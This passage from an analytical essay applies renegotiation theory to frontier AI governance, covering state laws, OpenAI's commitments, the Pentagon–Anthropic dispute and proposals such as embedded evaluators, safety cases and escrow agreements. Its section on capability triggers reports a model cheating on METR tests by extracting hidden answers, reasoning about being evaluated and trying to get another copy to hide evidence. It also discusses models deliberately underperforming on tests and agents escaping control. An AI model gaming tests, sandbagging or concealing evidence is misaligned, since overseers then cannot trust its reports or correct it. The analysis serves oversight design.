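California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, higher than the EU's, and counts fine-tuning and other later training towards it. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it partly regulates the company, as Ball recommends. Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

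Under SB 53, a developer can amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law makes the company keep its promises but leaves it largely free to decide what they are. The threshold is harder to change because the legislature has to amend the law. California's technology department must report by January 2027, and every year after, on whether the definitions need updating. The law as enacted does not require an outside audit.

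New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was changed before it took effect. In exchange for signing it, Governor Hochul obtained amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act still requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a voluntary certification scheme for developers. Ball's proposal is similar. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a higher standard of care, and these developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could update its standards without waiting for the legislature. A developer that disliked the terms could stay out, and its default outcome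 would be ordinary liability under existing law.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that limited investors' profits. In 2025 it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and give investors ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. In October 2025 they agreed not to, after OpenAI accepted conditions that included the following:

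- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

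The committee's power does not depend on a list of capabilities, so it should outlast changes in technology, but it does not require the committee to use it.

Without an agreement, the attorneys general could sue, but the case might be long and they might lose. OpenAI could keep its old structure, but SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on the change. The attorneys general lost some of their leverage once the restructuring was complete and investors held their shares, because it was then much harder to undo. This reverses the usual hold-up problem, in which the firm loses leverage once it has invested.

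They still had their powers under other laws. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and on 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

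Bonta sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), reports any claim that OpenAI broke its 2025 promises. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and he pointed to the safeguards OpenAI had added since July.

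The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. Bonta's more important demands are that the court order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Such an order could impose terms that OpenAI did not accept in 2025. The case had only just begun in early December.

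### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American AI companies signed contracts with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's Claude models were already in use on classified networks, subject to the company's terms of use. The department then asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

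Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate Americans' rights. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the restrictions as broader, complaining in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

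The disputed terms had become more important as the models improved. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays a report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on new terms. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days later.

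The Defense Department could have simply bought from another company. By 1 May it had arranged for xAI, Google and six other companies to supply its classified systems. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic could afford to lose the original contract. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, about 400 times the contract's maximum value. But the designation also threatened its sales to military contractors, and the company claims to have lost billions in business.

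The designation therefore made the default outcome worse for Anthropic than losing a customer. Suppose a company would lose 2 by accepting the department's terms and would normally lose nothing by walking away, so it walks away. If the government can impose a loss of 8 on a company that refuses, the company does better by accepting unless it thinks the chance of a court cancelling the penalty is above 75%.

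Two courts reached different conclusions about this power. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under one statute and the wider measures against Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found "unlawful retaliation." Popular AI (2026) emphasises in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the department remained free to stop buying it. Her ruling protected the default, in which either side can refuse to trade.

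On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a second statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this statute as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk, not hostile intent. The department had presented evidence that Claude refused some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

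This reasoning could affect any AI supplier, because developers nearly always train their own models and often update them. Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case in October. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies cannot promise safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

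On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, but no decision had been reported by early December.

It is hard to tell how much the dispute was about the two exceptions, because OpenAI says its own defence contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The contracts' wording may differ, or the department may have cared more about who decides whether a use is allowed.

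New capabilities also gave the government a reason to keep working with Anthropic. In May, Michael called Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now use a newer version through a government cloud service. Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. The Defense Department still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

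### Whose consent counts

| Terms | Who can change them | Is the firm's consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | No |
| EU high-risk duties and dates | Parliament and governments | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Its drafters, with the AI Office | Only to sign it |
| SB 53's threshold and duties | California's legislature | No |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The firm | The firm decides alone |
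| OpenAI's 2025 promises | OpenAI and the attorneys general | Yes, but the state can sue under other laws |
| Defence contract | Both parties | Yes, but the department can stop buying and may exclude the firm |

Requiring a firm's consent to new terms protects its investment only if the firm can rely on what happens when it refuses. Anthropic could reject new contract terms, but it could not make the department continue the old relationship or treat the refusal as an ordinary commercial decision. A company that expects this may invest less in safeguards that a powerful customer could later dislike.

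Under a statute, the firm cannot veto changes to the rules and has to guess what they will be. It may wait if it expects delays, or hide its progress to avoid stricter rules later (the ratchet effect).

The kind of compliance a developer invests in also matters. Suppose it can spend 6 on certification that satisfies only the current rule, or 10 on monitoring that would satisfy any likely rule. If it chooses certification and the rule changes, it will have to buy the monitoring as well. Certification therefore has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a change is below 40%. Frequent changes in the law can thus discourage early compliance with a particular standard and make more general safeguards a better investment.

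## Designs proposed for frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

The agreements now in force leave two gaps. Outsiders learn most of what they know about a frontier model from the company that built it, and few of them can stop the company if they object to what they learn. Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Renegotiation theory suggests five questions about each proposal: who observes the state of the world, what happens by default, whether both sides would later want to change the terms, whether someone could buy off a third party, and whether the action is reversible.

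### Triggers tied to measured capability

Most companies' safety policies already use capability triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. The argument for capability triggers is that they track the danger itself, whereas training compute is only a proxy for it. A developer also knows in advance when its duties will grow.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical agreement that tightens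 the developer's duties at a time horizon of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Reached |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Reached |

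METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI itself judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model did not reach even the lower of the company's two thresholds for self-improvement.

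If a regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a model had reached the 40-hour trigger, each could cite a figure from the same report, and a court would have no good way to choose between them. The regulator and developer could agree on a scoring rule when they sign, but that rule would affect the developer's incentives. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats more scores lower, so a developer trying to stay below the trigger has less reason to train its model not to cheat.

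Understated capabilities are a more general problem. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because its developer made little effort to bring it out, or because it recognized the test and held back. If an agreement leaves a firm worse off for having a capability, Banerjee and colleagues' theorem implies that no renegotiation-proof contract works for all preferences unless the regulator has evidence of its own. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests AI models, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

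Suppose that crossing a trigger costs a developer 10 in delay, and that a developer caught understating its model's capabilities bears the delay and pays a fine of 20. Understating is then worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above one third. But if the model is holding back without its developer's knowledge, neither side knows its true capabilities, and no fine can make the developer reveal them. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation, and OpenAI reported that the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that these problems were easy to see, and would worry more if a later model showed far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

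Even honest test results may not apply to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. They could then watch training and question staff instead of testing only the finished model. Both companies have also supported some compulsory review. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require every frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants a government agency with the power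 to block dangerous models.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It argued that their access would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated," as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
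| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they get far less access than an employee would. He adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. Because the promise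 was unilateral, OpenAI could follow it with narrower contracts without anyone's consent.

Evaluators bargain from a weak position because they get no access if talks fail. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, which could not be undone.

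Evaluators' dependence on developers can matter even when nobody offers a bribe. METR and Redwood told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, though they stood by the findings. Money can also create dependence. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which was already a business partner, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter by evaluators that sets minimum conditions for such work, including protection from retaliation, and opposes other significant business ties between evaluators and the companies they assess.

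One of Apollo's terms gives it some protection by letting it reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something employees told it. Apollo cannot publish the information itself unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose OpenAI would refuse 5% of the time for a harmless finding and 50% of the time for an embarrassing one. A reader who had put the chance of an embarrassing finding at 10% should raise it to about 53% after a refusal. Refusing therefore harms OpenAI even though Apollo cannot publish the finding.

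### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

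Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, gives the details of OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage.

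A safety case requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before work can continue, whereas a capability trigger lets work continue until someone shows that the model is dangerous. A safety case therefore weakens the developer's incentive to stay ignorant of the model's dangers, because work stops without evidence of safety.

OpenAI judges its own case, so its reviewers may not be independent. If three reviewers would each veto a dangerous run 40% of the time and judged independently, at least one would veto it 78% of the time. If they all depend on the same information and face the same pressure to proceed, the figure could be as low as 40%. An outside regulator might instead agree with the developer, late in an expensive run, that the remaining risk was small and waive the missing parts of the case. Developers that expected this would prepare less, as car makers did in the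 1970s. Earlier reviews help because the developer has spent less by then.

Unlike a pause in training, an escape during training may be irreversible. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

### A supervisor who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an outsider the power to stop a developer. It argues that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so they all move faster than any of them thinks wise. Axios had described the same problem in July in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

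Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate a concern through known steps, and can finally order the bank to act. Their contract would place a similar team inside each laboratory:

- The team could stop training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment.
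- The laboratories would pay for it through a common fund run by an independent body. The draft terms for that body limit any contributor to 20% of its funding, so it would need at least five contributors.
- A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
- Only the independent body could extend a short emergency stop.

For now, they ask each laboratory only to publish who can stop its work, how long it took to build a model, and how long an independent team needed to check it. The contract would come next and legislation last. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

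They concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most," because a laboratory facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want the contract to specify what happens in that case, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. They also propose that the stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed.

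The condition on signatures makes signing safer but does not by itself prevent withdrawal. The table gives invented gains for each of five laboratories.

| Laboratories under supervision | Gain of each supervised laboratory | Gain of each laboratory outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 6 |
| Four | 4.5 | 8 |
| Five | 6 | – |

If the contract requires all five signatures, every laboratory signs, because refusing would leave it with 3 instead of 6. Once the contract is in force, however, one laboratory could leave and get 8. A clause ending the contract after any withdrawal would leave that laboratory with only 3 if enforced, but the threat is not renegotiation-proof. The other four would each get 4.5 by continuing and only 3 by ending the contract, so they would agree to ignore the clause.

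The remaining four have no reason to leave. If one did, the other three would end the contract rather than continue with 2 each, so the laboratory that left would get 3 instead of 4.5. To keep all five, someone has to impose a loss of more than 2 on any laboratory that withdraws. A cloud provider could do this by cutting off the laboratory's computing power, but the laboratory could offer to pay the provider for an exception. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the contract will not keep an unwilling company in, so they eventually want a law.

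### Bonds, escrow and insurance

Payments to third parties can also penalize misconduct, as in Maskin and Moore's second way of avoiding renegotiation. With a bond, the developer deposits money that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. If the regulator receives the money, the two sides have no joint reason to waive the penalty, but the regulator gains from a false accusation. If an outsider receives it, the regulator no longer gains from a false accusation, but both sides can gain by settling before the outsider is paid.

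Escrow leaves the parties no time to settle after a specified event. A neutral agent holds the deposits from the start and pays them out as soon as the event occurs, though someone still has to establish that it did.

Insurers have a reason to find out how careful a developer is, because they lose their own money if they misjudge it. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and cuts the chance of an accident costing 100 from 10% to 5%. An uninsured developer takes the precaution because it reduces expected losses by 5. A developer with 90% cover saves only 0.5, so it takes the precaution only if doing so lowers its premium by more than 2.5. The insurer would save 4.5 and can afford that discount, but only if it can tell that the developer took the precaution.

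Insurers and developers cannot pay more than they have, so if an accident would cost 10,000 and the two together could pay 100, the premium will reflect only a small part of the harm. Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse would also remove part of the risk that an insurer would otherwise price. His certifiers' standards would have to make up for the lost incentive.

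### Moving limits and comparisons

An adaptive quota is a limit on development that changes as the regulator learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fixed fee with a hard quota still gives the best guarantee if the regulator also doesn't know how hard it is for the firm to learn or what the firm stands to gain.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one shared metric, but has not specified a threshold.

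Using perplexity avoids the dispute over cheating because the measure doesn't depend on completing tasks. Like compute thresholds, it may still miss abilities that a model gains in later training. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's scheme, the quota changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a developer's assurances should not be enough to raise it. An evaluator who reported to the regulator could supply the information needed to change those beliefs. Even then, if a developer had good private news, both it and the regulator could gain from an exception.

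Laboratories can also check one another, since rivals have the necessary skills and don't depend on each other for fees. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well as its own, but some of the general-purpose models behaved in worrying ways, especially when people tried to misuse them.

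Comparing laboratories makes it harder for one of them to understate what its models can do. In the earlier example, a laboratory loses 10 by reporting honestly and 30 if it is caught understating. If comparison exposes a lone offender 80% of the time, the laboratory would lose an average of 24 by understating, so it reports honestly. But if all the laboratories understate together and the chance of exposure falls to 10%, each loses an average of only 3. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's yardstick scheme fails in the same way when firms coordinate their reports.

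*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have all participating developers stop if any of their models failed a set of tests. One version uses a single auditor. A laboratory that exposed a rival's failure would have to stop too, so an outside auditor is a better choice than the laboratories themselves. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could make comparison easier, but it could also help the laboratories agree on lenient tests.

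### Agreements that expire

Short agreements limit the damage from a badly chosen term. OpenAI and Transluce, for example, plan to follow their six-week assessment with one that lasts about eight weeks and has broader access. Rosenbacke and colleagues would dissolve their independent body after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part.

With fixed review dates, the outcome depends on what happens if the parties don't agree on new terms. Suppose an evaluator's access is worth 10 to the regulator and costs the developer 4. If access ends on the review date, the two sides split the gain of 6 equally, so the regulator pays 7 to renew. If the old terms continue until both sides accept new ones, the evaluator keeps its access and the regulator doesn't pay again. Continuing the old terms also protects an evaluator that has just published an unwelcome report. An evaluator that needs the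 developer to renew its contract has a reason to be lenient.

The next table applies the five questions to each design.

| Design | Who observes the state? | Default outcome | Would both sides want to change it? | Can someone buy off a third party? | Is the action reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Developer and its evaluators | Existing duties continue | Yes, if the measure is plainly wrong | Yes, through access or future work | Stricter duties are; a release may not be |
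| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, within agreed limits | No access | Yes, if disclosure would hurt both | Yes, through pay, access or other business | Access is; a leaked secret is not |
| Safety case | Mainly the developer | No training | Yes, once the risk looks small and stopping is expensive | No outsider decides at present | A pause is; an escape may not be |
| Independent supervisor | Supervisor | Work continues unless stopped | Yes, after one laboratory leaves | Harder with pooled pay | A stop is |
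| Bond or escrow | Whoever confirms the breach | Developer gets its money back | Yes, if an outsider would be paid | Yes, if the recipient is known in advance | A payment to an outsider usually is not |
| Insurance | Insurer, in part | No cover | Possibly, at renewal | Harder, as the insurer's money is at stake | A premium is; an accident may not be |
| Adaptive quota | Regulator, in part | Development stops at the quota | Yes, if the developer has good private news | Only if an evaluator informs the regulator | Development is not |
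| Comparison | Rivals or a shared auditor | Each laboratory's report stands | Yes, if all prefer lenient tests | Yes, through mutual leniency | A correction is; a release may not be |
| Short agreement | Depends on its terms | Expiry or continuation | Yes, if conditions have changed | Yes, through the promise of renewal | The terms are; past releases may not be |

### An agreement with money in escrow

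An invented agreement shows how some of these parts can work together. A developer wants to release a model and can first spend 24 on safeguards. Release earns the developer 30. It benefits the public by 10 if the safeguards work and harms the public by 40 if they don't. An embedded evaluator, paid from a common fund, tells the developer and the regulator whether the safeguards work, but neither side could prove it in court. Both sides are risk-neutral and split any gain from bargaining equally.

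Without an agreement, the regulator can refuse the release and demand concessions. Release with working safeguards is worth 40 to the two sides together, and they split this equally, so each gets 20. This is less than the 24 the developer would have to invest, so it doesn't invest. No contract between these two alone can raise the developer's reward above 20, by the reasoning of Maskin and Moore's first theorem.

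At signing, the developer places 30 in escrow with a third party and the regulator places 20. When the model is ready, the developer declares whether its safeguards work. If it says they don't, the agreement forbids release and both sides get their deposits back. If it says they do, the regulator either allows a free release or challenges the claim. A challenge blocks the release, and the escrow agent immediately pays the whole 50 to a charity. The two sides can then bargain again.

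| After the developer says the safeguards work | They work | They don't work |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's payoff if it accepts | 10 | −35 |
| Regulator's payoff if it challenges | 20 − 20 = 0 | −20 |
| Regulator's choice | Accept | Challenge |
| Developer's payoff | 30 | −30, or −5 if they settle first |
| Developer's payoff if it had said they don't work | 20 | 0 |

The −35 arises because a regulator that had allowed a dangerous release would pay the developer 35 to hold the model back. The developer's payoffs exclude the cost of the safeguards. The developer does best by telling the truth in both cases, so it earns 30 − 24 = 6 if it invests and nothing if it doesn't.

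The escrow agent has to pay immediately. If the parties could settle between a challenge and the payment, a regulator that challenged an honest developer would end up with 25 instead of 10. The charity must also be outside the government, since a payment to the treasury would not deter the regulator.

The regulator might still arrange for the charity to return some of the money. To make this harder, the agent could pick the charity at random from a long list after the challenge. A false challenge costs the regulator 10, and a charity can return at most 50, so the regulator would need secret deals with more than a fifth of the charities on the list to profit.

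### A capability that nobody foresaw

Suppose both sides discover after signing that the model can break into computer systems on its own. The safeguards work as agreed, but nobody designed them for this. A full release would still earn the developer 30 but would now cause the public a loss of 50. A release to vetted security teams, which isn't in the agreement, would be worth 40 to the two sides together if the safeguards work and nothing if they don't.

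If the developer claims its right to a full release, the regulator will challenge the claim. Challenging leaves the regulator with 0, while accepting would leave it with −20 because it would have to pay the developer to switch to a vetted release. The developer does better to give up that right by saying that its safeguards don't work. The parties then negotiate a vetted release and get 20 each.

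| Term | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No release until the developer makes its declaration | Holds | It is still possible, and neither side gains by dropping it |
| Evaluator's access | Holds if it is worth more to the regulator than it costs the developer | Both sides need to know whether a vetted release is safe |
| Free full release if the safeguards work | Bargained away | A vetted release is worth more to the two sides together |
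| Developer's reward of 30 | Falls to 20 | Bargaining starts from no release |
| Deposits | Go back unused | The developer avoids a challenge |
| Truthful declaration | Fails | The developer gains by denying that its safeguards work |

A developer that foresees this kind of surprise, even without knowing what it will be, will invest only if it thinks the chance is 60% or less. To protect the developer's reward without naming the capability, the parties could agree that if a new capability blocks a release, the regulator owes 10 to a developer whose safeguards have passed specified tests. In bargaining over any replacement worth 40, the developer would then get 30 and the regulator 10, as they originally intended. Neither would gain from disputing whether the capability was new, because their payoffs would be the same either way.

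The tests can be imperfect. If working safeguards always pass, the developer will still invest in them as long as it would fail at least 40% of the time without them. But the parties must choose the tests when they sign the agreement, because afterwards each would favor tests that suited it.

This clause cannot help if the developer has already published the model's weights, so the ban on release has to apply from the day the parties sign.
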